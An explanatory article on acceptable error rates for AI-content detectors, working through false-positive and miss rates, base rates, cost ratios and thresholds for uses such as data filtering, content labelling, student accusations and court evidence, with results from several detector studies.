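# Acceptable Error Rates for AI-Content Detectors in Different Uses

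## What does an AI-content detector report, and what errors can it make?

An AI-content detector is a program that scores how likely a text, image or recording is to have been made by generative AI. Teachers use detectors to check essays, platforms use them to decide which images to label, and dataset builders use them to remove machine-made text. CELT, the University of Kentucky's teaching centre, dates the first detector to January 2023 and counts dozens since. That date fits detectors sold to the public, but research detectors are older. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) cites examples from 2019.

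A detector can flag something a person made or miss something AI made. How often it can make either error before it does more harm than good depends on what people do with the result. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview by the US standards agency NIST, says more generally that the value of any such technique varies with its use and context.

### How a detector arrives at a score

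Hans and colleagues sort text detectors into two types, and *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) makes much the same distinction.

One family of detectors consists of trained classifiers, neural networks that learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how they built their own company's detector. They began with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, to avoid mislabelling AI text as human. For some of these, a language model wrote a counterpart on the same topic. After a first round of training, they ran the network over the rest of the human documents, collected those it wrongly flagged as AI-written, generated counterparts to them, and trained again. The second round is the important one for error rates, because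 most examples are so easy that the network stops learning from them, while its false positives show where human and machine prose are similar.

The other family tests how predictable a text is to a language model, and needs little or no training data. The usual measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −log p over the passage, where p is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text before it. Models tend to produce likely words, so their output tends to score low. *DetectGPT* (2023) compares the passage's probability with that of slightly reworded versions, because machine text tends to be near a local peak in probability, where small changes make it less probable.

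Raw perplexity can fail to identify AI text when the prompt is unusual. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and the answer had a higher perplexity than the average human text. Their method, Binoculars, therefore divides a passage's perplexity by a baseline, which is the perplexity of one model's predictions as measured by a closely related model. A low ratio suggests that AI wrote the passage. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as AI-generated.

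The opposite error, flagging human writing as AI-generated, is harder to fix because people write predictable prose too. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) gives the examples of people writing in a second language and technical fields that use standard phrasing. Emi and Spero add that perplexity methods fail on human documents in language models' training data, such as the Declaration of Independence.

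Image detectors have a similar history, which Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images*. Early methods checked shadows and anatomy, later classifiers looked for traces in an image's texture and frequencies, and then came methods that test how well a generator can reconstruct the image. These reconstruction methods add noise to the image, use an image-generating model to remove it, and measure how much the result differs from the original. The difference is usually smaller for AI-made images than for photographs, though the gap shrinks as generators improve. For speech, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, examine a detector that combines a pre-trained speech model with a classifier and scores how genuine each clip of about four seconds sounds.

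Provenance data is a watermark or signed metadata that the generator, camera or editing program attaches to a file to record how it was made. *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes this system for C2PA, the industry coalition behind the main standard. A detector can examine any item without cooperation from these tools, but it can only infer the item's origin from traces in the finished product.

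### From score to verdict

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) write the detector's score as s, a number from 0 to 1, and flag a text if s ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold. The vendor usually supplies a default threshold, but choosing it is a policy decision, since nothing in the text being checked determines it.

A detector's percentage score is not necessarily the probability that AI wrote the text. In Schnell's example, an instructor sees "98% AI-generated" on a student's essay. The figure might be the probability that AI produced the essay, but it might also be a rescaled model score, a rank within some reference collection, or the share of sentences that look AI-like. Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check student work, reports something close to the last of these. In *How should I review the AI Writing report?*, Turnitin defines the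 percentage as the amount of qualifying text that likely came from a language model. A score of 40% therefore means that 40% of the qualifying text likely came from a language model, not that there is a 40% chance the student cheated. According to Turnitin's *Why is the AI Writing Detection report score showing as \*%?*, instructors see an asterisk in place of any score from 1% to 19%, to avoid false positives.

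Some products report labels, and the user must decide which ones count as a flag. The commercial text detectors GPTZero and Pangram, for example, label texts "AI", "Mixed" or "Human". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both on admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. Such control text predates capable chatbots, so nearly every flag on it must be a mistake. GPTZero rarely made mistakes when only "AI" counted as a flag, but made about ten times as many when "Mixed" also counted and the required confidence was lower.

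Thresholds also do not carry over from one detector to another. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports the share of human texts that eight open-source detectors flagged at the same nominal thresholds. At 0.5, Binoculars flagged none of the texts, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23.2% and LLMDet flagged 96%. The best threshold for a single detector also depends on the type of text. Jabarian and Imas found that OriginalityAI, another commercial detector, separated human from AI text best at a threshold of 0.003 for novel excerpts and 0.72 for résumés.

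### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 documents, of which AI wrote 100, and a detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text.

| | AI-made | Human-made | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9 | 99 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 891 | 901 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-made items that the detector flags, here 9 of 900, or 1%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of AI-made items that it does not flag, here 10 of 100, or 10%. The catch rate, or sensitivity, is the share of AI-made items that it does flag, here 90%. Each rate is calculated within one column, so it describes how the detector behaves when the origin of the text is already known.

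The base rate is the share of all items that are AI-made, here 10%, and it depends on the setting in which the detector is used. The positive predictive value, read from the table's top row, is the share of flagged items that are AI-made, here 90 of 99, or 90.9%. People often mistake the false-positive rate for the share of flags that are wrong. In this table the false-positive rate is 1%, but one flag in eleven is wrong.

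Raising a detector's threshold reduces false positives but misses more AI text, because the detector stops flagging both the human and the AI texts that score between the old and new thresholds. Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages and matching AI versions. As they raised Pangram's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, its false-positive rate fell from 0.10% to zero, while the share of GPT-4.1 text it missed rose from 0.45% to 1.61%. Zero errors in 1,992 passages is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.15%. GPTZero's false-positive rate stayed at 0.71% throughout. Its scores evidently cluster at the two ends of the scale, so changing the threshold has very little effect.

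Better engineering can reduce both errors together, but only up to a point. Schnell gives a formula for the limit. Suppose that human and AI texts are equally common and that an ideal detector knows exactly how probable every possible text is from each source. It always picks the more likely source, so it errs whenever a text came from the less likely one. Its average error is ½ × (1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce identical distributions of text and 1 if no text could come from both. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible detector is wrong 5% of the time. Error-free detection would require a TV of 1. Longer texts may increase TV by supplying more evidence, but moving the detector's threshold does not change it.

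### The base-rate effect

The same detector's flags are right less often when AI wrote fewer of the documents. Its catch rate is still 90% and its false-positive rate 1%. If AI wrote half of the 1,000 documents, the detector flags 450 AI texts and 5 human ones, so 98.9% of its flags are right. If AI wrote a tenth, 90.9% are right, as the table shows. If AI wrote a hundredth, the detector flags 9 of the 10 AI texts and about 10 of the 990 human ones, so only 47.6% of its flags are right, and a flagged text is more likely to be human than AI.

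In general, with base rate b, catch rate c and false-positive rate f:

positive predictive value = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

When b is small, human texts so outnumber AI ones that the result depends mostly on f. In Schnell's example, a detector with a 95% catch rate and a 5% false-positive rate is run on 10,000 essays, of which 1% are AI-made. It produces 95 correct flags and about 495 wrong ones, so only 16% of its flags are right. It catches a slightly larger share of AI text than the detector above, but its flags are a third as likely to be right.

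An unflagged result, by contrast, becomes more reliable as AI text becomes rarer. If half of the documents are AI-made, about 9% of the unflagged ones are AI-made. If 1% are AI-made, the share among unflagged documents is about 0.1%.

In practice, users do not know the base rate. An instructor, for example, buys a detector because they don't know how many students used a chatbot. Any general claim about how many flags are correct therefore depends on an assumed base rate. Emi and Spero, for instance, dismiss a competitor's detector with a 9.24% false-positive rate, arguing that most documents are human-written and so most of its flags would be wrong. That conclusion holds only if fewer than about one document in twelve is AI-made. Above that share, most of the flags are right, although a 9% chance of wrongly flagging each human author may still be intolerable.

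### What "99% accurate" leaves out

Accuracy is the share of all items, human and AI together, that a detector classifies correctly. It depends on both error rates and on the test set's mix of human and AI items. The detector above is 94.5% accurate when half the documents are AI-made. When 1% are, its accuracy rises to 98.9%, even though most of its flags are then wrong. A program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on the same documents.

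A detector's accuracy also depends on the kind of text it is tested on. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, which advertised its detector as 98% accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content, close to a coin toss, and the company had trained or tuned the model only for academic text. The final order, as the FTC describes it, bars Workado from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence.

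More technical summaries can also give a misleading picture of how a detector will perform in use. Researchers on fake speech usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false positives and false negatives are equally common. Zhou and Wang's detector had an equal error rate of 0.21% on its home test. With the same threshold, it rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech in a different collection of recordings. The equal error rate on the new collection was 11.2%, which makes the detector look weaker but still usable. However, that figure assumes a new threshold that could only be chosen by someone who already knew which recordings were genuine. For text, Hans and colleagues object to another common measure, the area under the curve (the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one). They found that it is often unrelated to the share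 of AI texts a detector catches when its false-positive rate has to stay below 1%.

A more useful report states the catch rate at a fixed false-positive rate, as Emi and Spero do at 1% and Hans and colleagues do at 0.01%. Both numbers still depend on the human text used to set the detector's threshold. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark text gave higher false-positive rates on real web pages.

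### Who bears the errors

An institution can cap the rate of one type of error and set the detector's threshold to meet that cap. The right cap depends on how the harms of the two errors compare, and those harms fall on different people in different uses. When a detector is used to filter bulk data, such as text for training a language model, both errors mostly harm whoever uses the data, because false positives remove good human documents and false negatives leave in unwanted AI ones. When a platform labels content, false positives harm people whose own photographs or writing are labeled as AI, and false negatives harm viewers who take synthetic items for real ones. If a university relies on a detector to accuse students of misconduct, a false positive harms an innocent student, while a false negative harms classmates who did their own work and anyone who relies on the grade. In court, a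 false positive harms a party if the judge or jury comes to distrust that party's genuine recording or document, and a false negative harms a party if fabricated evidence against them goes unchallenged.

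## How do the costs of the two errors set the acceptable rate?

The cost ratio, r, is the harm of one false positive divided by the harm of one false negative. If wrongly labelling a photographer's picture as AI does five times as much harm as leaving a synthetic picture unlabelled, r is 5. Only the relative size of the two harms affects the decision, because multiplying every cost by the same constant leaves the best decisions unchanged (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*). The cost ratio and the base rate together determine how strong the evidence must be before a user should act on it.

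### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Suppose that p is the probability that a particular item is AI-made, and count harm in units of one false negative. Flagging the item does harm only if a person made it, so the expected harm of flagging is (1 − p) × r. Leaving it alone does harm only if AI made it, so the expected harm of doing nothing is p. Flagging is the better choice when (1 − p) × r ≤ p, which rearranges to:

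p ≥ r / (r + 1)

If the two errors are equally bad, the user should act on anything that is more likely than not to be AI-made. If a false positive is 5 times as bad as a false negative (r = 5), the probability must be at least 83%, and if it is 99 times as bad (r = 99), at least 99%. If a false negative is worse, r is below 1 and the required probability falls below 50%. Elkan's example is a large credit card payment, which a bank may sensibly refuse even though it is probably legitimate.

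Doctors sometimes use the same relation in reverse, to infer how a patient weighs the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a biopsy for prostate cancer only if his risk were 20% or more. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, which makes r one quarter.

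A detector's score is usually not p, so the user has to work p out from the score and the base rate. The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more often it occurs with AI-made items than with human-made ones. With base rate b, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an item is AI-made:

p / (1 − p) = likelihood ratio × b / (1 − b)

Flagging is worthwhile when these odds are at least r. The best threshold therefore flags an item when:

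likelihood ratio ≥ r × (1 − b) / b

With a base rate of 10% and a cost ratio of 5, the user should flag only items whose scores are at least 45 times as common among AI-made items as among human-made ones.

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived this rule in 1954 while working on the detection of electronic signals, according to Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*. Swets and his co-authors recommend it for problems as varied as HIV screening and finding cracks in airplane wings, and say that few people who make such decisions know of it.

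### What to count as a cost

The derivation above assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. When they do cost something, r is the extra cost of flagging a human-made item rather than leaving it alone, divided by the extra cost of missing an AI-made item rather than catching it. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) uses figures from a study of lead-poisoning tests, in which a missed case cost $6,159, a detected case $4,361, a false alarm $168 and a correct all-clear $63. Dividing the cost of a false alarm by the cost of a missed case gives a ratio of 0.027. The correct ratio is 105/1,798, or 0.058, about twice as high, because detecting a case saves only $1,798 of the $6,159 that missing it would cost.

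Catching AI-made work also undoes only part of the harm, which raises r. For instance, a university that correctly identifies an AI-written essay still has to pay for a hearing.

Analysts can also easily count the same harm twice. Elkan found this mistake in the cost table for a dataset of German loan applicants that researchers used to test classifiers. The table charged the bank 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid and nothing for refusing one who would have defaulted, although the bank's cash position after a refusal is the same in both cases. A platform would make a similar mistake if it counted a photographer's lost income as a cost of a wrong label and the same income as a benefit of not labelling the picture.

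The ratio depends on the material too. *DACTYL* (2025), a dataset for training and testing detectors, favours a high threshold for its own purposes to limit false positives. But it notes that a fake one-star review on Amazon can damage a seller's reputation and mislead buyers, which makes a missed AI review more harmful.

Anyone using the formula has to decide whose costs to include. Kaivanto and Steel ask whether a medical threshold reflects the costs of the patient, the doctor, the hospital or the insurer. Similarly, a university that counts only its own staff time and legal exposure will get a lower r than one that also counts what a wrongly accused student could lose.

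### The highest false-positive rate worth accepting

Many users get only a verdict from a detector, or have to decide whether to use one at all. They need to know whether acting on its flags would do more good than ignoring them.

As before, c is the catch rate and f the false-positive rate. If the user does nothing, every AI-made item gets through, and the average harm per item is b. If the user acts on the flags, the detector still misses some AI-made items, which costs b × (1 − c), and it wrongly flags some human-made ones, which costs (1 − b) × f × r. Acting on the flags is at least as good as doing nothing when:

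b × (1 − c) + (1 − b) × f × r ≤ b

Subtracting b × (1 − c) from both sides and dividing by (1 − b) × r gives a ceiling on the false-positive rate:

f ≤ c × b / ((1 − b) × r)

A detector meets this ceiling if and only if its positive predictive value is at least r / (r + 1), so the condition for the whole set of flags has the same form as the condition for a single item.

The table applies the formula to one detector with a 90% catch rate, using illustrative inputs. Real base rates vary between platforms, courses and courts, and the cost ratios are judgments about harm that others might make differently.

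| Use | Base rate | Cost ratio | Probability needed to act | FPR ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering bulk data | 24% | 1 | 50% | 28% |
| Labelling content | 10% | 5 | 83% | 2% |
| Accusing students | 10% | 99 | 99% | 0.1% |
| Court evidence | 1% | 10 | 91% | 0.09% |

With these inputs, the detector could wrongly flag more than a quarter of human-written documents and still be worth using as a filter. If a university used it to accuse students, it could wrongly flag only about one human-written essay in a thousand. The cost ratio for court evidence is about a tenth of the ratio for accusations, yet the ceilings are almost the same, because the example assumes that fabricated exhibits are rare. There are 99 genuine exhibits for every fake, compared with nine human-written essays for every AI-written one. (The 91% applies to treating one exhibit as fake; a legal standard of proof applies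 to the case as a whole.)

The ceiling is a break-even point, so a detector that only just meets it is no better than no detector. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 pictures and the detector catches 900 of the 1,000 that are AI-made. Suppose also that a false positive does five times as much harm as a true positive does good (r = 5). At a false-positive rate of 2%, the detector flags 180 of the 9,000 genuine pictures, which cancels the whole benefit. At 1% it flags 90, and half of the benefit remains. The medical paper on decision curves measures this remaining benefit as net benefit, which is true positives minus r times false positives, divided by the number of cases.

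A threshold can also meet the ceiling without being the best one, because the ceiling applies to the average over strong and weak flags. In the test by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram's false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.1 was 0.10%, just under the 0.11% ceiling for accusations with a detector that catches nearly all AI text. But scores between 0.1 and 0.9 were only about 12 times as common among the GPT-4.1 passages as among the human ones, and that figure is rough because only two human passages scored in that range. An accusation with the table's inputs requires a likelihood ratio of 891, so a university should ignore flags with those scores. Someone filtering bulk data needs a ratio of only about 3 and should act on them.

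### How far the answers move

The next table changes one input at a time, still starting from a 90% catch rate.

| Use | Ceiling | Catch rate 50% | Cost ratio doubled | Base rate halved | Base rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering bulk data | 28% | 16% | 14% | 12% | 83% |
| Labelling content | 2% | 1.1% | 1% | 0.95% | 4.5% |
| Accusing students | 0.10% | 0.06% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.23% |
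| Court evidence | 0.09% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.18% |

The catch rate has the least room to raise the ceiling, since a detector that caught everything would have a ceiling only a ninth higher than one that catches 90%. The ceiling is inversely proportional to the cost ratio, so doubling the ratio halves the ceiling. The base rate has a stronger effect when AI-made items are common, because raising it adds AI-made items and also leaves fewer human-made items to wrongly flag.

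Kaivanto and Steel use tuberculosis testing to show how much the base rate can matter. They keep the test and the cost ratio the same and change only how common the disease is. At the prevalence they use for the United States, 0.05%, the best threshold has a false-positive rate below 2%. At the prevalence they use for Lusaka province, Zambia, 0.87%, the best threshold's false-positive rate is 78%, because missing a case is so costly that it is better to err heavily towards treatment.

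The inputs are often uncertain by much more than a factor of two. An instructor may not know whether AI wrote 1% or 30% of the essays in a course, and the ceiling for accusations is 0.009% in the first case and 0.39% in the second. If the base rate is 10% but the university sets the cost ratio at 10 instead of 99, the ceiling rises to 1%. These figures are therefore reliable only to an order of magnitude. That is enough to distinguish the acceptable rate for filtering from the rate for accusations, but not to tell whether accusations or court evidence require the lower rate.

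### Capping the false-positive rate

If an institution cannot agree on a cost ratio or has no estimate of the base rate, Jabarian and Imas propose that it choose a policy cap, the highest false-positive rate it will accept. It then runs each candidate detector on human-written text from the relevant setting, adjusts the detector's threshold until the false-positive rate is no higher than the cap, and compares the resulting false-negative rates. This makes detectors with different scoring scales comparable. Chicago Booth Review's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* adds that the institution should check that the false-negative rate is acceptable.

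Swets and colleagues describe the same goal for diagnostic tests in general, which is to set the highest tolerable false-positive rate and then catch as many true cases as possible. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) applies this approach to research abstracts. It places the threshold at the 99th percentile of detector scores for human-written abstracts, so that 1% of them score at or above it, and then measures the share of AI rewrites that the detector catches. It also tests a combination of 23 detectors that flags an abstract if any one of them does. A cap has to apply to such a combination as a whole, because if each detector had a 1% false-positive rate and their errors were independent, the combination would wrongly flag about 21% of human abstracts.

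When a detector's scores are coarse, a small change in the cap on false positives can greatly change how much AI text it catches. In Jabarian and Imas's test, GPTZero caught nothing under a cap of 0.5%, because the lowest false-positive rate it could reach while flagging anything was 0.71%. Under a cap of 1%, it missed at most 3% of the AI passages.

A common alternative is the threshold that maximises the catch rate minus the false-positive rate, a quantity that statisticians call Youden's J. It seems neutral, but it contains a hidden cost ratio. The average harm per item, b × (1 − c) + (1 − b) × f × r, is equal to:

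b − b × (c − f × r × (1 − b) / b)

Minimising this harm is the same as maximising c − f only if r = b / (1 − b). The two errors are then equally costly if half the items are AI-made. If a tenth are AI-made, maximising c − f counts a false positive as only one ninth as bad as a miss, and if a hundredth are, as one ninety-ninth. When AI use is rare, most people would want the opposite, with a false accusation counted as worse than a miss. In *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, Smits (2010) objects to using the index in medical testing because its implied cost ratio changes with how common the disease is.

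Choosing the threshold with the highest accuracy on a balanced test set treats the two errors as equally bad and assumes that half of the items are AI-made. *READER* (2026), which introduces a new text detector, chooses its competitors' thresholds this way. This gives the competitors their best benchmark scores, but the thresholds are unsuitable for deciding whom to accuse.

A policy cap avoids this hidden cost ratio, but it ignores the base rate. Suppose a university caps the false positive rate at 1% and its detector catches 90% of AI text. In a course where AI wrote half of the essays, acting on flags is worthwhile as long as a false accusation is no more than 90 times as bad as a miss. Where AI wrote a tenth, the limit is 10 times. Where AI wrote a hundredth, the limit is 0.9, so the university would have to believe that falsely accusing a student is less bad than missing one who used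 AI. Kaivanto and Steel apply the rule in reverse in the same way, to find the values that would justify the 5% significance level in science. They caution that these values may not be anyone's actual reasons for choosing that level.

The two methods work best together. An institution can calculate the ceiling from a cost ratio and the lowest base rate it considers plausible, then set its cap below that ceiling. It can then use the cap to find each detector's threshold and see which detector misses the least AI content.

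A cap on the false-positive rate holds only for text similar to the sample used to set the threshold. In *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a threshold that gave Binoculars a 5% false-positive rate on 200-token passages gave 29% on 10-token passages, while the rate for a simpler detector based on log-likelihood fell to 1%. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average false-positive rate back to 5%. The language of the text also affects the rate. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), a threshold set on English text to give a 5% false-positive rate wrongly flagged 11.82% of human-written Spanish texts.

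The sample also has to be large enough to test the cap. Jabarian and Imas's strictest cap was 0.01%, but Pangram's measured rate under it was 0.05%, or one passage in 1,992. A sample of that size is too small to distinguish 0.01% from zero. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is below the 0.1% ceiling for accusations, a tester would need about 3,000 human-written texts with no false flags.

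Some detectors have no threshold that meets all of an institution's requirements. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 on research abstracts from 2023 to 2025. At thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6, Pangram flagged about 15% of the unmodified abstracts and about 80% of those lightly edited by a language model. Some of the unmodified abstracts may themselves contain AI text, so 15% probably overstates the false-positive rate. At a threshold of 0.5, GPTZero flagged about half of the lightly edited abstracts and missed 38% of the AI rewrites. If no threshold brings a detector's error rate down to the acceptable level, the user should not act on its flags.

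### The demand for zero false positives

A cost ratio of 99 means that a university would accept one false accusation in exchange for catching 99 students who had used AI. Some people would reject any such exchange, because the innocent student did not agree to it and gets nothing from it. On this view, a university owes it to each student not to punish them for something they did not do, however many others it catches. The cost ratio r in the formula is then infinite, and the only acceptable false-positive rate is zero.

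The harms behind this objection can be severe. *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that students whose theses score above 20% on an AI detector can lose their degrees. It also reports that a detector flagged a Renmin University professor's three years of fieldwork as highly suspect. The paper argues that decisions with serious consequences should not be based on a text's origin.

The usual reply to a demand for zero false positives is that no detector in use guarantees it, and vendors themselves report rates above zero. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* quotes a rate of 0.2% for its competitor Copyleaks and describes that as 50 times Pangram's own, which would put Pangram's at 0.004%. Even at that rate, a university that checked 50,000 human-written essays a year would expect two false flags. A detector that produced no false positives in a test could still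 produce them in use. The only threshold certain to produce none is one that flags nothing, so demanding zero amounts to demanding that detectors not be used for accusations.

Someone who makes the objection can accept that conclusion. *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* comes close to it, recommending that universities assess drafts, revision logs and oral defences instead of relying on a single detector score. But these methods also produce mistakes. An examiner can misread a revision log, or wrongly conclude that a nervous student did not write the thesis. If any risk of a false accusation were unacceptable, a university could never accuse anyone.

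The objection therefore needs a reason to treat a detector's errors differently. One possible reason is that a student can explain a gap in a revision log or answer an examiner's question, but can say little in response to a detector's score. This is a good argument against accusing a student based on a score alone. It is much weaker when a flag only leads an instructor to ask about the essay, since a mistaken question does far less harm than a mistaken accusation, and it doesn't apply to removing documents from a dataset.

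## Do published error rates hold where the detector is used?

A cap on false positives protects people only if the detector's false-positive rate on their own writing is below it. Most users cannot observe that rate, so they rely on figures from vendors or researchers. The published figures for the leading commercial text detectors are very good, but how well they apply elsewhere depends on how closely the texts a user checks resemble the ones in the test.

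### The most favourable results

Jabarian and Imas provide the strongest evidence in favour of commercial detectors. Their 1,992 human passages all predate 2020 and come from six public collections: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a passage of similar length and content to match every human one. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across genres and, for missed AI text, across both genres and models. RoBERTa is an older open-source detector trained on GPT-2 output.

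| Detector | FPR | FNR | FPR, under 50 words | FNR, under 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.75% | 0–2% | 0–2.5% | 0–22% |
| OriginalityAI | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | – | – |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 0–3.3% | 0–44% |
| RoBERTa | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | 29–49% | 0–44% |

All three commercial detectors made most of their errors on reviews, the shortest texts. Pangram flagged none of the novel excerpts or résumés. OriginalityAI has no figures for passages under 50 words because it rejected some of them as too short. The high miss rates in the last column are for news snippets. These rates are multiples of one ninth, which implies a sample of about nine, so Pangram's 22% is two missed snippets.

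These are best-case figures, because Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold for each genre that best separated these same passages. A user has to choose a threshold before knowing which passages are AI-written. With a single threshold of 0.5 for every genre, OriginalityAI missed 37% of the Claude Opus 4 passages and 16% of the GPT-4.1 passages. At that threshold, Pangram and GPTZero each missed less than 3% of the passages from any model.

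Tests on public collections raise another doubt, because a vendor may have trained its detector on some of the same texts. Private writing largely avoids this problem. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, by Isley, Gaebler and Goel, covers nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. Applicants in the 2020, 2021 and 2022 cycles wrote essentially without chatbots, because OpenAI released ChatGPT one day before the 2022 deadline. The table shows how often two detectors flagged these applicants' essays, as a range over the three cycles.

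| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with a flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram "AI" | 0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram "AI" or "Mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Under the strict rules in the top two rows, the detectors almost never flagged an essay. This is good evidence that the low rates in the Jabarian and Imas test were not due only to familiar texts. But an admissions office judges applicants, and someone who submits five essays has five chances of being wrongly flagged. Isley and his co-authors therefore chose detector settings by the applicant column and kept only the two that averaged below 1%.

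The two columns also suggest that false flags were spread across applicants rather than concentrated on a few. In 2020, each of the two looser rules flagged 1.4% of essays. If flags were independent across essays, about 6.8% of applicants with five essays would have had at least one. The actual figures were 6.4% for GPTZero and 6.3% for Pangram. If the detectors had been reacting to some applicants' habitual style, those applicants would have had several flags each, and the share of applicants flagged would have been closer to 1.4%.

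Before scoring the essays, the researchers also removed headers and copies of the essay questions from applicants' files. This changed the label on 1,015 essays across all six cycles, 865 of them from AI to not AI. An office that uploaded the raw files would have had several hundred more flags, many of them caused by text the applicant did not write.

### The same threshold on different text

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* shows how much a false-positive rate can change. Visokay and colleagues tested a freely downloadable model from Pangram's company and Binoculars, the detector based on predictability. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human-written benchmark text, then ran both on web pages published before chatbots existed.

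The control pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive that scans the web several times a year. The researchers sampled pages from 30 scans between January 2019 and December 2021 and counted every flag as a false positive. They sampled later pages from the same archive in the same way, so the control pages represent the kind of text they wanted to measure, which a benchmark might not. Some control pages could contain text from early models such as GPT-2, and counting that text as human would overstate the detectors' false positive rates. To check, the researchers ran Pangram 4, the company's commercial detector, on a random 20,100 of the control pages. The open model had flagged 1,593 of these. Pangram 4 flagged two, neither of which the open model had flagged, so early machine text can explain very few of the open model's flags.

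The open model flagged 4.5% of the English-only control pages, more than four times the rate the researchers had set for it. It flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages, where the archive detected English and at least one other language. This may be partly because the researchers scored these pages with the English settings. The archive's language tags can also pick up a menu or footer in another language, so a page tagged as bilingual may not have a bilingual author. Binoculars flagged only 2.8% of the same pages, so the high rate was specific to the open model.

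The open model's false positives also clustered by website. The paper's interpretation is that the detector reacts to the template that pages on one site usually share, including menus, notices and standard phrases, and so flags page after page whatever their individual content. The average false-positive rate is of little use to the owner of such a site, because the detector may flag nearly all of their pages and none on other sites.

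Even among English-only pages, the two detectors had trouble with different material:

| Pre-2022 English-only pages | Open Pangram model | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Sites ending in .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Sites ending in .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Sites most central in the web's link network | 7.9% | 3.8% |

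A university choosing between the two on the overall figures would pick Binoculars, which did worse on universities' own pages.

Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 pages, which shows that a commercial detector's very low error rate can hold on messy, real material. A free detector from the same company did hundreds of times worse on the same pages, so an error rate applies only to the product it was measured on. The commercial result should be read with caution, because Pangram's detector should do best on web text from before 2022. Its developers trained it on human documents from 2021 or earlier.

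### Detectors left at their default settings

Users of open-source detectors often have no calibrated threshold and may settle on 0.5 because it is the middle of the scale. *Who Writes What* reprints a table of false positive rates from RAID, a large public benchmark for text detectors. At 0.5, a detector called GLTR flagged 99.3% of human texts, and a RoBERTa model trained to recognise ChatGPT flagged 15.8%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 cut GLTR's rate to 0.05%, but the RoBERTa model still flagged 10.4%, and another detector, LLMDet, flagged 75.3%.

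A detector's error rate on a benchmark does not reliably hold on other texts. On RAID, a RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 output flagged 6.6% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5. In the Jabarian and Imas test, what appears to be the same detector flagged 95% of human passages at the same threshold. The texts differed, and the two teams may also have processed the scores differently.

### Missed AI text

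Catch rates can fall just as sharply. In *Synthetic Sources?*, a study of how often AI search engines cite AI-written pages, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) first tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from RAID and 200 AI texts. Neither detector made a mistake. The researchers then collected 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists and experts had identified as publishing AI-generated material. Pangram missed 31.4% of these articles and GPTZero about 30%.

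Those miss rates assume that AI wrote all 105 articles, which the researchers could not confirm. The two detectors disagreed on 19 articles, and the reported totals imply that both judged 23 to be human. Even if people wrote those 23 and AI wrote the rest, Pangram missed about 12% and GPTZero about 11%. The researchers could learn little from the clean benchmark result about how either detector performed on the articles they were studying, so they treated their later estimates as a lower bound.

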